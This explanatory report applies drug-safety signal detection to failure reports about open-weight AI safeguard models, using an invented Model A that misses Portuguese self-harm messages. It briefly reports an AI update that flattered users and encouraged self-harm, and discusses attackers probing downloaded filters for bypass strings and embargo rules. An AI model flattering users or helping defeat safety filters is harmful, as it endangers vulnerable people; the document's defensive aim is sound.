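In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), Evans, Waller and Davis developed the PRR using Britain's Yellow Card reports and set three minimum criteria for it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists these criteria alongside the thresholds analysts commonly use for the other measures.

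| Measure | Usual threshold | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a corrected chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 4.0, with 36.5 and 24 reports |
| ROR | Lower limit above 1, with at least 3 reports (some analysts require 5) | Lower limit 2.7, with 24 reports |
| IC | Lower limit above 0 | Lower limit 0.88 |

Model A passes every test. Specialists call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting", or an alert, to distinguish it from a signal in the full sense. An alert becomes a signal only after someone has checked that the problem is new and read the reports behind it.

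A PRR of 4.0 does not mean that Model A misses four times as many Portuguese messages as other models do. If the developer fixed a bug that caused 100 of the other 176 complaints, the 24 misses would be 24 out of 100 complaints, and the PRR would rise to 8.0 even though the model missed as many messages as before. For this reason among others, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these measures to rank drugs by safety. A fair ranking would require people to report every drug's problems equally often, and usually nobody can show that they do.

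### One failure sent twenty times

Now suppose that 20 of the 24 reports about Model A concern a single message, because one deployer's software resent the report each time someone opened the case. Once staff merge the 20 into one, Model A has 5 such reports out of 181. The PRR falls to (5 / 181) / 0.03, or 0.92, and the alert disappears.

That result does not show that Model A is free of the problem either. With only five cases, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.3, so these misses could still be twice as common among Model A's reports as among other models' reports.

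Merging would not help if the deployer had sent 20 different messages. They would still have passed through the same engine, threshold and policy, and perhaps the same conscientious moderator would have chosen them all. The interval and the chi-squared test assume that reports are independent, and *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) lists violations of that assumption among the method's main pitfalls. A simple safeguard would be to count deployers as well as messages and to require, say, three different deployers before treating an alert as a possible fault in the model.

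### How well the statistics work in medicine

Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on 15 new drugs that had attracted the most reports in Britain. Between 1996 and 1998, the drugs produced 481 alerts. Known reactions accounted for 70% of them, and another 13% probably came from the illness that the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, or about 80 alerts, needed further evaluation. The high share of known reactions is reassuring, because a method that picked pairs of drugs and reactions at random would not keep finding real ones. But an assessor would still set aside about five alerts for each one worth pursuing.

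*Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (Alvarez et al., 2010) tested whether the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would have detected drug reactions earlier than regulators' usual methods. The study took 405 medically important reactions added to European product information between 2003 and 2007 and checked when each would have triggered an alert in EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of reports.

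| Result | Reactions |
|---|---|
| Statistics came first | 217 (53.6%) |
| Usual methods came first | 79 |
| No statistical alert during the study | 109 |

When statistics found a reaction first, the lead averaged 2.45 years. The method produced 1,561 alerts that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for every reaction found early. The average probably overstates the lead somewhat, because the researchers knew which reactions regulators had eventually accepted. An assessor looking at the same alert two years earlier might have found a few reports with little detail and put them aside. Alvarez and colleagues recommend using the statistics in addition to established methods, which is sensible because the PRR found 188 reactions late or not at all.

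The choice between PRR, ROR and IC matters less than the choice of threshold. PROTECT, a European research consortium, compared 15 versions of these and similar tests on 220 products in seven databases. No measure beat all the others, but performance depended heavily on the threshold. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* concludes that an organisation can pick whichever measure is easiest to run and explain, then set the threshold by weighing early warning against the number of alerts its staff can examine. The PRR would be adequate for a database of safeguard failures with two part-time staff.

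Chance produces fewer false alerts than these numbers might suggest. *Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) measured this by shuffling real reports so that no true link between drug and reaction remained, then counting how many pairs still triggered an alert. For all 110 countries in the analysis, the shuffled data produced less than 15% as many alerts as the real data. The study recommends at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for one that is not specific to a country. Shuffling measures only the false alerts caused by chance, not those caused by other factors, such as a newspaper story that prompts people to report a particular reaction.

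The invented database, with 2,000 reports from several countries, would fall short of the 5,000. Problems can also go undetected in a small database. With a tenth as many reports in the same proportions, Model A would have two or three reports of missed Portuguese messages about self-harm and might not reach the minimum of three.

### Publicity

People report a problem more often once they have heard of it. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, against 0.03 expected. That was not enough to trigger an alert. After a fraudulent paper, since retracted, claimed that the vaccine was linked to autism, there were 42 reports in 1999, against 0.4 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues add that autism then began to be reported more often than expected after other vaccines too, although none of them causes it.

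The equivalent for safeguard models would be an article about Model A's failures in Portuguese. Model A's deployers would search their logs and report failures, while other models' deployers would not look. Unlike the link between the vaccine and autism, these failures would be real, but the reports could not show whether Model A fails in Portuguese more often than other models do. An analyst can check for this by plotting the ratio month by month. If it was already high before the article appeared, publicity cannot fully explain it.

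### Masking by a dominant problem

Many reports of a problem with one product can hide the same problem in another. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and they account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase. These reports raise the number of cases an analyst expects for every other drug. By 2003, there were 15 reports for the antidepressant venlafaxine against 23 expected, so nothing seemed wrong. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports about statins, there were 14 reports against 6 expected. With the statin reports included, the excess did not show until 2010.

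Suppose a campaign group tests a popular rival, Model C, and adds 600 reports to the invented database, 500 of them about missed Portuguese messages on self-harm. Such misses would then make up 554 of the 2,400 reports about models other than A, or 23%. Model A's 12% would look low by comparison, and its PRR would drop from 4.0 to 0.52 even though Model A had not changed.

*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that serious masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. A new database of model failures would be small, and nearly every event in it would be rarely reported, so analysts should routinely repeat each calculation without the largest contributor.

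### Reporting that changes with age

Reports about some drugs peak in the first 18 months after approval, a pattern known as the Weber effect. Cutroneo and colleagues caution that it does not hold for every drug. If reports of every kind rose and fell together, the PRR would not change, because it compares shares of reports. But a change in the mix of reports as a product gets older can distort the PRR.

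A safeguard model would probably draw many complaints about installation in its early weeks. If Model A received 400 of these on top of its 200 other reports, the 24 Portuguese misses would be 4% of the total, and the PRR would be only 1.3. The complaints would hide a fault that deployers had already found. Analysts could leave installation problems out of the calculation or compare Model A with other models at the same age.

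PROTECT found that alerts become less reliable over a product's lifetime, whichever measure the analyst uses. In medicine, this is a reason to watch new drugs most closely. Safeguard models often have successors within a year, so many may never get past the period when the mix of reports is least stable.

### Uneven user groups

An apparent link between polio vaccine and stunted growth in VigiBase disappears when an analyst looks only at reports for young children. Compared with every other product, the vaccine has 36 reports of stunted growth against 11 expected. The expected number is low because most of the other products go to adults, who have stopped growing. Among children between 28 days and 2 years old, there are 34 reports against 31 expected.

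Language could mislead an analyst of safeguard failures in the same way. Suppose Model A is popular in Brazil, so 80 of its 200 reports concern Portuguese content, compared with 180 of the 1,800 reports about other models. Suppose also that missed messages about self-harm make up 24 of the 80 Portuguese reports for Model A and 54 of the 180 for the others. Both shares are 30%, so the PRR among Portuguese reports is 1.0. The original PRR of 4.0 came entirely from Model A's larger share of Portuguese reports.

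Model A may still be faulty. If it is bad at Portuguese in general, deployers will send many reports about Portuguese, and restricting the comparison to that language hides the fault. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with cancer drugs. A drug that damages the heart may look normal beside other cancer drugs, because many of those also damage the heart. They recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

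Combining reports from uneven groups can also hide a problem. VigiBase has 59 reports of breast cancer with finasteride, a drug prescribed mostly to men, against 47 expected, a difference that chance could explain. Among men alone there are 47 reports against 1 expected, because breast cancer is rare in men, although studies of patient registries disagree about whether the drug is responsible. For the antibiotic ceftriaxone and hepatitis, there are fewer reports than expected overall (297 against 350) but more than expected among patients over 85 (31 against 13). Looking at each group separately, as PROTECT recommends for age and country, works better than combining the groups into one adjusted figure. For safeguard models, the natural groups are languages and kinds of content.

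Sometimes a product's purpose fully explains why reports about it mention one subject unusually often. Doctors prescribe edaravone for the nerve disease ALS, so reports about edaravone often mention ALS. Mila's guardrail checks only chatbot replies about suicide, so every report of a wrong verdict from it would concern suicide. In a pooled database, those reports would trigger an alert however well the guardrail worked.

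### READUS-PV and the flood of papers

The arithmetic takes minutes and some of the data are free, which has caused problems in medicine. Anyone can analyse FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's public database. Researchers published 600 papers reporting such analyses in 2024 and had passed that number by mid-September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). The journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped accepting them that July, and *Frontiers in Pharmacology* began requiring independent validation. Many of the papers overstate their results. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a review of 100 randomly chosen studies in which researchers often treated an excess of reports as proof that the drug was to blame, or based advice for doctors on it.

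READUS-PV is a guideline meant to improve how researchers report these analyses. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* explains that 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a checklist of 14 items, plus four for the abstract. The guideline covers only how researchers describe an analysis, not how they should carry it out, so a poor study could satisfy the checklist. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls the guideline's value in reducing false positives "speculative", because nobody has yet tested it on published work.

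Michele Fusaroli, speaking on the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast, compares an alert to a fire alarm, which can go off without a fire. False alarms frighten patients away from useful drugs, take up assessors' time, and eventually lead people to ignore alerts. He expects journal bans to fail because other journals will publish the rejected papers. He would rather editors require researchers to review the individual cases and look for evidence elsewhere.

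A public database of safeguard failures would invite the same misuse, and competitors would also have a commercial motive. A competitor could truthfully publish that Portuguese self-harm misses are "four times more prominent" in reports about Model A, and most readers would take this as a measure of how often the model fails. The database's operator could publish each ratio with the four counts used to calculate it, the number of deployers those counts come from, the results by language and whether a tester reproduced the failure. Knowing whether a failure was reproduced is more useful than the rest, and drug regulators cannot offer it.

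### Whether today's trackers could support this

Existing channels produce far too few reports for statistical analysis. Users started only two threads in eleven months on the Hugging Face page for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, and neither was clearly about a wrong verdict. At that rate, a hundred such pages would yield about 220 threads a year. Collecting 5,000 would take 23 years, and by then every model in the database would be obsolete. GitHub issues might come in faster, but nobody has separated reports of wrong verdicts from installation problems there. The AI incident databases hold more entries, but these rarely identify a safeguard model, so the analyst could not fill in the row for Model A.

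More reports would not help much unless they included the exact version, and most forms have no field for it. Suppose that 40 of Model A's 200 reports come from a badly compressed copy and include 20 of the 24 Portuguese misses. These misses would make up half of the copy's reports but only 2.5% of the original's, slightly less than the 3% for other models. If the database recorded all 200 reports as "Model A", the PRR would be 4.0, and the complaint would go to the original developer, whose file did not cause the problem.

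Reporters also need to use the same words. Drug safety staff code reactions with MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, but they still do so inconsistently, and one person may record as a single term what another splits into several. Reports on safeguard models have no shared dictionary. If half of the people reporting on Model A wrote "suicide" where everyone else wrote "self-harm", its PRR for self-harm would fall from 4.0 to 2.0. Model A would also have 12 reports of "suicide" while other models had none, so the fault would look unique to Model A. FLARE-AI's published definitions for each field would make reports easier to combine, but reporters would still need an agreed list of content types. A short list would be enough at first if people used it consistently.

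The result also depends on how staff count false alarms, because the calculation uses all 200 of Model A's reports. If one deployer sent a monthly summary of 5,000 false alarms and staff counted each one as a report, Portuguese misses would fall from 12% of Model A's reports to about 0.5%. Counting the summary as one report would leave the share almost unchanged. Analysts could avoid this problem by comparing misses only with other misses.

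Until there are several thousand reports, reading them works better than statistics. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* notes that many drug signals still begin that way, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre publishes a guidebook on reviewing small collections of cases by hand. One person could read 220 reports a year in a few days and would very likely notice that three of them concerned Portuguese and self-harm, even if one called it "suicide" and another gave no version number.

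### Turning reports into shared tests

A tester can safely rerun a safeguard model, so one credible report is enough to suggest a test for every open-weight model, including those nobody has complained about.

The scheduled test has 300 Portuguese and 300 English messages about self-harm. The tester would add 300 harmless Portuguese messages on related subjects, such as recovery or a news story, because a model that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Running all 900 messages through 20 models would produce 18,000 verdicts, which would take five hours at one per second. The results might look like these invented ones.

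| Model | Portuguese self-harm missed | English self-harm missed | Harmless Portuguese flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 of 300 (32%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Model B | 24 of 300 (8%) | 18 of 300 (6%) | 105 of 300 (35%) |
| Model C | 90 of 300 (30%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 9 of 300 (3%) |

The 95% interval for Model A's 32% rate in Portuguese is about 27% to 37%, far from its rate in English, so the model is particularly weak in Portuguese. Model C is almost as bad as Model A in Portuguese, and it is equally bad in English. If no Portuguese-speaking deployer used Model C, no analysis of reports could have found its weakness in Portuguese. Model B misses few messages but would overwhelm a forum's moderators with false alarms.

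These rates don't depend on who chose to report, so publicity and masking cannot distort them. The rates also allow direct comparisons between models, which disproportionality measures do not.

The test needs new messages. Deployers reported the existing ones because Model A had failed on them, so if every model were tested on those, Model A would miss nearly all of them and every other model would look better, even if all the models were equally good. The tester can use the reported messages to decide what the new ones should cover, but should not count them in the score.

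Differences in the models' policies complicate the comparison, as they did in the *BabelSafe* results. The tester can give the same written rule to every model that accepts one. The tester should include a model with fixed categories only if its documentation covers self-harm, and should report which models used the written rule and which used fixed categories.

A large collection of tests will produce chance findings, just as a large drug database does. Running 200 tests on each of 20 models gives 4,000 comparisons. If none of the models had any special weakness, a 5% significance level would still flag about 200 of them. The tester can rerun those 200 with newly written messages, which should leave about ten, and then retest the ten in the same way. Drug analysts can't generate new data like this, so they have to wait for more patients to fall ill.

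Reports can reveal failures that tests miss. Tests will not show that a forum's software cuts off long messages, and someone has to think of each test first. For example, nobody would write 300 test messages in a mixture of Portuguese and gaming slang until a moderator had reported one that got through.

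## Correcting a model that cannot be recalled

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's general open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and OpenAI could not roll back.

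The developer of the hypothetical Model A has the same difficulty. Tests have confirmed that the model misses 32% of Portuguese messages about self-harm, but the developer cannot correct this unless someone else makes a change.

### Seven corrections, from mildest to strongest

The times in this table are rough estimates for a small developer.

| Action | Who can do it | How fast | Does it reach downloaded copies? | Does it reach derivatives? |
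|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the model card | Developer | Hours | Only if deployers reread the page | Only if their makers amend their own cards |
| Warn known deployers | Developer, or a group such as ROOST | A day or two | Where the deployer gets the warning and acts | Where the maker passes it on |
| Publish a corrected policy or threshold | Developer | Days, with testing | Yes, once the deployer changes the setting | Sometimes, but each copy needs its own test |
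| Add a second check | Deployer | Hours for a keyword rule, weeks for another model | Yes, in that deployer's product | Yes, in that deployer's product |
| Release a new version | Developer | Weeks or months | Only when deployers install it | Only when their makers rebuild them |
| Mark the old version as superseded | Developer | Minutes | No | No |
| Restrict the old version on the hosting site | Hosting site | Hours or days | No | Only if the site restricts them too |

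The strongest actions do the least for people who already have the model. A drug withdrawal works partly because patients use up their pills and pharmacies stop selling more, but a model file never runs out. A second check can protect the invented forum the same evening. Its technical volunteer could write a rule that sends a moderator any message containing common Portuguese phrases about self-harm. The rule would miss indirect messages but work with any version of the model.

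Changing a setting is also quick, though it may not be enough. The teenager's message scored 0.18 and the reworded example 0.21, so lowering the threshold for Portuguese from 0.5 to 0.2 would catch only the reworded example. A threshold of 0.15 would catch both, but it would still miss a similar message on the parenting site in Lisbon, whose compressed copy of the model scored it 0.12. A new policy text would not help the forum much, since the simpler rule the tester tried barely changed the score.

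When the developer releases a new version, it should keep the old one available under its own version number, with a notice at the top of the page. Testers need the old file to reproduce failures that people report later. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 57% of major versions and 65% of minor ones were missing from the model owner's repositories. Replacing the file under the same name would deliver the fix to deployers whose software downloads the latest copy each time it starts, but it would also change the verdicts they get without warning.

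A hosting site has good reason to restrict a file that contains malicious code or a deliberately planted weakness. Restricting Model A is harder to justify because it still catches most messages about self-harm in both languages, and a small platform that could not download it might run no filter at all.

### What happened with 462 medicines

Drug regulators can order a product off the market, but they have often been slow to do so. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason for these withdrawals, and deaths were among the reasons for a quarter of them.

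For 71% of the withdrawn drugs, the best available evidence was case reports, which describe what happened to individual patients. Randomised trials or systematic reviews were available for only 7%. Reliance on case reports has declined, from 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the later group contained only 26 drugs. Regulators acted on weak evidence because better evidence would have taken years and exposed more patients to the drugs. The developer of a safeguard model rarely has to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting, because it can quickly run its own tests for the fault.

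The median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Part of that improvement may not be real, because a drug launched in 2005 could not have had a 15-year delay by 2013. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that drugs whose harms were reported sooner were not withdrawn any faster after the report.

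Negotiation can cause some of the delay. Lexchin (2015), in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted the label of the painkiller rofecoxib to warn of heart risks that a trial had revealed. Industry objected, and the talks took more than a year. The text ended up under "precautions", which is less prominent than "warnings", and described the clinical significance of the risk as unknown. The developer of Model A could amend its model card today without anyone's agreement, but it would be just as tempted to choose mild words.

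Countries also differed widely in which drugs they withdrew. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew 63 of the drugs and European countries 309. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker regulators, but they had no data on where each drug had been sold, and a country cannot withdraw a drug it never approved. A model file is the same in every country, but if Model A's developer publishes its warning only in English, the people who most need it are the least likely to read it.

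### Whether warnings change what people do

Regulators warn about drugs far more often than they withdraw them. *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses published data on British warnings, comparing prescribing a year after each warning with the level that earlier trends predicted.

| Action or channel | Average fall in prescribing |
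|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the drug | 78% |
| New restriction on its use | 34% |
| Notice to "be aware" of a risk | 11% |
| Letter sent directly to health professionals | 47% |
| Article in a drug safety bulletin | 13% |

Letters may have carried more drastic news than bulletins, but they were also more effective when the comparison covered only new restrictions (42% for letters, 17% for bulletins). This is a reason for developers to write to each known deployer rather than rely on a posted notice.

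Other research suggests that a typical warning has less effect. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, compared advisories from four countries with places or periods without one. Across 20 advisories that did not concern dosage, use of the drug fell by an average of 5.8% (95% interval 0.7% to 10.9%). Advisories with instructions for doctors had no clearly greater effect than those that only described the risk.

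The comparison groups make the lower figure more believable because they account for changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers also tend to study warnings that attracted attention, and 26 of the 40 studies in the British review covered just four classes of drug. But Morrow and colleagues left out any advisory that had another intervention within six months, so their average describes warnings sent once and not followed up. *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes* (de Vries, Denig and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 60 studies of European warning letters and found a consistently strong effect for only 30 of 103 outcomes. Warnings about more serious risks did not produce a stronger response.

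Warnings seem to work better when they appear at the moment of decision. Spain's health service added an alert to its prescribing software about flutamide, a prostate cancer drug that some doctors also gave to women. Prescriptions for women immediately fell by 34%, according to *Impact of a health alert and its implementation on flutamide prescriptions*, even though doctors overrode 13 of an estimated 30 alerts. In the Valencia region, a national safety warning did not reduce the use of fast-acting fentanyl for pain unrelated to cancer. Adding extra steps for doctors prescribing it for such pain did reduce its use, but *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* shows that prescriptions rose again soon after the extra steps ended. An Irish survey, *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*,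 also recommends alerts in patients' electronic records and a clear decision about who has to act on a warning letter.

Safeguard models could have a similar alert. Each time an inference engine or moderation program loads a model, it could compare the file's checksum with a public list of versions that have known faults and notify the operator if it finds a match. The program would download the whole list and check it locally, so the check would not reveal which model a platform runs. The alert would reach even operators who downloaded their copies long ago, if they update the program. Derivatives have different checksums, so each would need its own entry in the list.

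### How quickly users install a fix

Even deployers who hear about a new version may take months to install it. The best figures come from Maven, a system for sharing Java software libraries. According to *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025), packages that relied directly on a vulnerable library took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix.

Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 Maven vulnerabilities to the projects that depended on the affected libraries. Projects without Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates automatically, took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a fixed release. Those that had set Dependabot to propose every new version took 10.4 days, but only 8.5% of adoptions happened with that setting in place. The tool may not account for the whole difference, because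 better-run projects may be more likely to use it. Both medians cover only projects that adopted a fix, so they don't measure how many never will.

Software projects probably change their models less often than their libraries. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 323 open-source projects that use pre-trained models. The projects changed their models in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, a third as often as they changed their libraries. Developers also tended to add models without removing old ones, sometimes to check the output of a model they already used. The study covers models of every kind and does not focus on safety fixes, but it suggests that a deployer might install a corrected Model A for new features and leave the faulty version checking private messages.

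Some of this caution is justified, because a retrained safeguard model can change its verdict on any message, whereas a library update usually aims to keep everything else working as before. Fully automatic updates would be risky. The deployer's software could instead fetch the new version, run both versions on a few hundred of the deployer's own messages, and show a moderator where they disagree. The developer should assume that many copies of the faulty version will still be running a year later, and keep the model card's advice on thresholds and second checks in place for at least that long.

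### When a fix breaks something else

Fixes that reduce misses often increase false alarms. The next table continues the invented example by comparing version 1.2 of Model A with two possible fixes: a lower threshold for Portuguese and a retrained version 1.3. Each test has 300 messages.

| Invented test | Version 1.2, threshold 0.5 | Version 1.2, threshold 0.15 for Portuguese | Version 1.3, threshold 0.5 |
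|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese self-harm missed | 96 (32%) | 45 (15%) | 27 (9%) |
| Harmless Portuguese on related subjects flagged | 12 (4%) | 75 (25%) | 33 (11%) |
| Portuguese threats missed | 30 (10%) | 18 (6%) | 54 (18%) |
| English self-harm missed | 15 (5%) | 15 (5%) | 18 (6%) |

Suppose the forum receives 100 Portuguese messages about self-harm in a month and 2,000 harmless ones on related subjects, such as recovery. The lower threshold would catch 17 more of the self-harm messages but create 420 more false alarms, or about 25 for each extra message caught. Version 1.3 would catch 23 more and create 140 more false alarms, or about six for each. At one minute per message, the lower threshold would add about seven hours a month to the moderators' work. That may be acceptable for a few weeks, but if the work becomes too much, they may start approving flagged messages without reading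 them.

The retraining nearly doubled the share of Portuguese threats that the model misses. A developer who tested only the reported problem would not find this, and would think version 1.3 was better. The small rise in missed English messages could easily be chance.

Totals can hide changes too. Version 1.3 might have reached 27 misses by catching 80 of the 96 messages that version 1.2 missed and losing 11 that it used to catch. The developer should read those 11, because they may share a feature, such as Brazilian slang. Before it replaces an old version, a new one should pass these tests:

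- On newly written messages of the reported kind, it misses no more than a stated share, such as 10%.
- It flags no more than a stated share, such as 12%, of harmless messages on the same subject.
- In every other language and category that the model card lists, misses and false alarms rise by no more than three percentage points.
- Its output keeps the same format, so that deployers' software can still read the score or the final word.
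- The compressed copies that the developer publishes, and the inference engines it recommends, give nearly the same results as the original file.

The developer should set the limits before seeing the results. With 300 messages, chance alone can shift a result by three points, so the developer should repeat a narrowly failed test with new messages. Version 1.3 passes the first two tests and clearly fails the third.

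Instead of waiting for version 1.4, the forum could run both existing versions and flag a message if either one does. This would miss at most 9% of messages about self-harm and 10% of threats, and it would flag between 11% and 15% of harmless messages. It would also take about twice as much computing, which is probably manageable for a small forum but may be too much for a platform that checks ten million posts a day.

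Warnings also have unintended effects. In the studies that Weatherburn and colleagues pooled, prescriptions of substitute drugs rose by an average of 28%. The health problems that the warnings were meant to prevent fell by 10%, but unintended health problems rose by 7%. Both health figures are based on only seven outcomes. Goedecke et al. (2018) reviewed 153 studies of regulatory action and found that few researchers looked for such effects.

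Warnings about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, may have done harm by discouraging its use. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* reports a 38% fall in its use among patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Some of these patients presumably kept smoking.

Researchers still disagree about a more serious case, the FDA's warnings from 2003 that antidepressants might cause suicidal thoughts in young people. Some concluded that doctors then prescribed fewer antidepressants and that more young people died by suicide as a result. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defend the warnings, which followed placebo-controlled trials that had found an increased risk. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) found 34 studies of depression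 and suicide after the warnings, but only 11 met its standards for research design.

A deployer who reads that Model A fails in Portuguese might switch to Model B, a hypothetical alternative, and get too many false alarms to handle. Another might turn filtering off. The developer should therefore use the notice to explain what still works, recommend a temporary measure, and give that measure's false alarm rate.

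### Tracing derivatives

The developer of Model A has to find the derivatives before it can ask anyone to rebuild them. A search of the hosting site is a sensible start because some makers name the original model on their page, but others rename the file or leave out its origin.

Casper and colleagues describe two technical ways to identify a derivative. A developer can watermark the weights before release, for example with an unusual response to a secret input or a faint pattern in the weight values. Or a researcher can compare the weights of two models and test statistically whether one descends from the other. Comparing two models takes little computation, but charting every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also cannot handle models merged from several others.

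The usual ways of making a derivative model, which are compression, further training and merging, can all make watermarks undetectable. Developers may not be using watermarks much anyway. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most widely downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of any method for tracing copies, though some developers may have used one without saying so.

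It may be easier to find models with a known fault by testing how they behave than by tracing their ancestry. The developer of Model A could run the 900 test messages through every public model that might be a derivative. Any model that fails in the same way needs a warning, whatever its history. The developer could then post the warning on that model's page, give its maker the results and offer the corrected weights. This method would miss derivatives that companies keep on their own servers.

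Once a model's weights are public, hosting sites have more influence than developers. Tse and colleagues see these sites as the natural place for controls, and recommend monitoring the derivatives they host and sharing early warnings. They also note that the original model's restrictions on use often disappear when people upload derivatives. Warnings could disappear in the same way. A site could reduce this problem by automatically showing a warning about an original model on the page of every derivative that names that model. The derivative's maker could remove the warning after uploading test results that show the derivative is sound.

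A developer can also prepare for corrections before release. It could invite people to leave an email address when they download the model, and use the address only for safety notices. Requiring an address would produce a longer list but would deter some small platforms, and the list still wouldn't include people who got the file elsewhere.

Releasing a model in stages lets the developer look for faults while it can still withdraw the file. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write their framework, released its general model GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The developer of a safeguard model could do the same on a smaller scale by first giving each new version to a dozen deployers who work in different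 languages. A month of corrections from their moderators might have revealed Model A's weakness in Portuguese.

### Publishing a failure or keeping it private

A public report of a failure warns deployers, but it also informs attackers. For this reason, people who know about a software security flaw often keep it private until a fix is ready, a practice called an embargo.

The case for publishing a failure is particularly strong with open-weight models because the developer does not know who runs them. If 400 platforms used Model A and the developer had contact details for 20, a private warning would leave the other 380 unprotected. Secrecy may also achieve less than it seems to, because an attacker can download the model and look for weaknesses with no monitoring and no limit on attempts. Once the fix is out, the attacker can run the old and new versions on the same messages to see what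 changed.

The argument for an embargo is that most people who misuse a platform lack the skill or patience to search for a string of symbols that defeats a filter, but they can paste one from a social media post. Publication also helps attackers immediately, while deployers take months to install a fix, and there may not be one yet. In the Maven study, the public record of a vulnerability appeared before the fixed release in 17.9% of cases, and users then waited between a few days and more than four months for the fix.

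Some library maintainers fix vulnerabilities silently, without mentioning the problem, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. Hasan and colleagues found that few users benefited from this head start. When a silent fix came out before the public record, 88.3% of the adoptions they observed still happened after the record appeared. Publication did not prompt many of the adoptions either. Most updates were routine, and only 7% of a sample of the related discussions mentioned the vulnerability.

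Deployers need to know that a weakness exists so they can take precautions, but attackers gain most from knowing how to exploit it. It therefore helps to treat these two kinds of information separately. How long to wait before disclosure can then depend on the type of failure, as in this suggested rule.

| Type of failure | Whom to tell first | When to tell the public | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
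| False alarms | Anyone, on the developer's public page | At once | Private messages |
| Misses of ordinary messages, where nobody tried to evade the filter | The developer | Within a week, with a precaution | The test messages |
| Fault in one derivative or inference engine | Its maker | Within a week, naming the exact version | The test messages |
| Reliable way to defeat the filter, with no known use | The developer and CERT/CC, in private | That it exists, within two weeks; how it works, 30 days after a fix or after 90 days without one | Working examples, until the method is public |
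| Method that attackers already use | The developer and CERT/CC, the same day | That it exists, at once, with a precaution; how it works, as soon as deployers can block it | Examples that are not already public |

Ninety days is a common limit in software security. It gives the developer time to fix a failure but prevents the developer from keeping it secret indefinitely. The 30 days after a fix are a compromise, since the Maven figures suggest that most users without automatic updates would still be running the old version at that point. Waiting for all of them to update would mean never publishing, and researchers who build better filters need to know how the old ones failed.

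The second row is the most debatable, because someone who wants to encourage self-harm could read the notice about Model A and switch to Portuguese. But Portuguese speakers on these platforms already write in Portuguese, so the filter misses messages it should catch every day, even without an attacker. The developer should publish the notice within the week, in Portuguese as well as English. It could state the miss rate and recommend a threshold of 0.15 or a second check, but keep the 300 test messages private. If the developer later learns of a string of symbols that makes the model pass anything, it should at first disclose only that a bypass exists and advise deployers to send messages with unusual runs of symbols to a moderator. This would still give attackers a hint, but deployers would otherwise have no way to protect themselves.

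## Who should run the reporting system and under what rules

The choice of operator affects what people report and what happens afterwards. Under a rule that keeps a method of bypassing a filter secret for up to 90 days, someone must hold the secret and publish it on time. If Model A's developer does this, it decides when the public learns about a fault in its own product. If a regulator does it, a forum may hesitate to admit that it left a teenager's message unanswered.

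### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The last column of the table suggests an option for each choice in a system for safeguard models.

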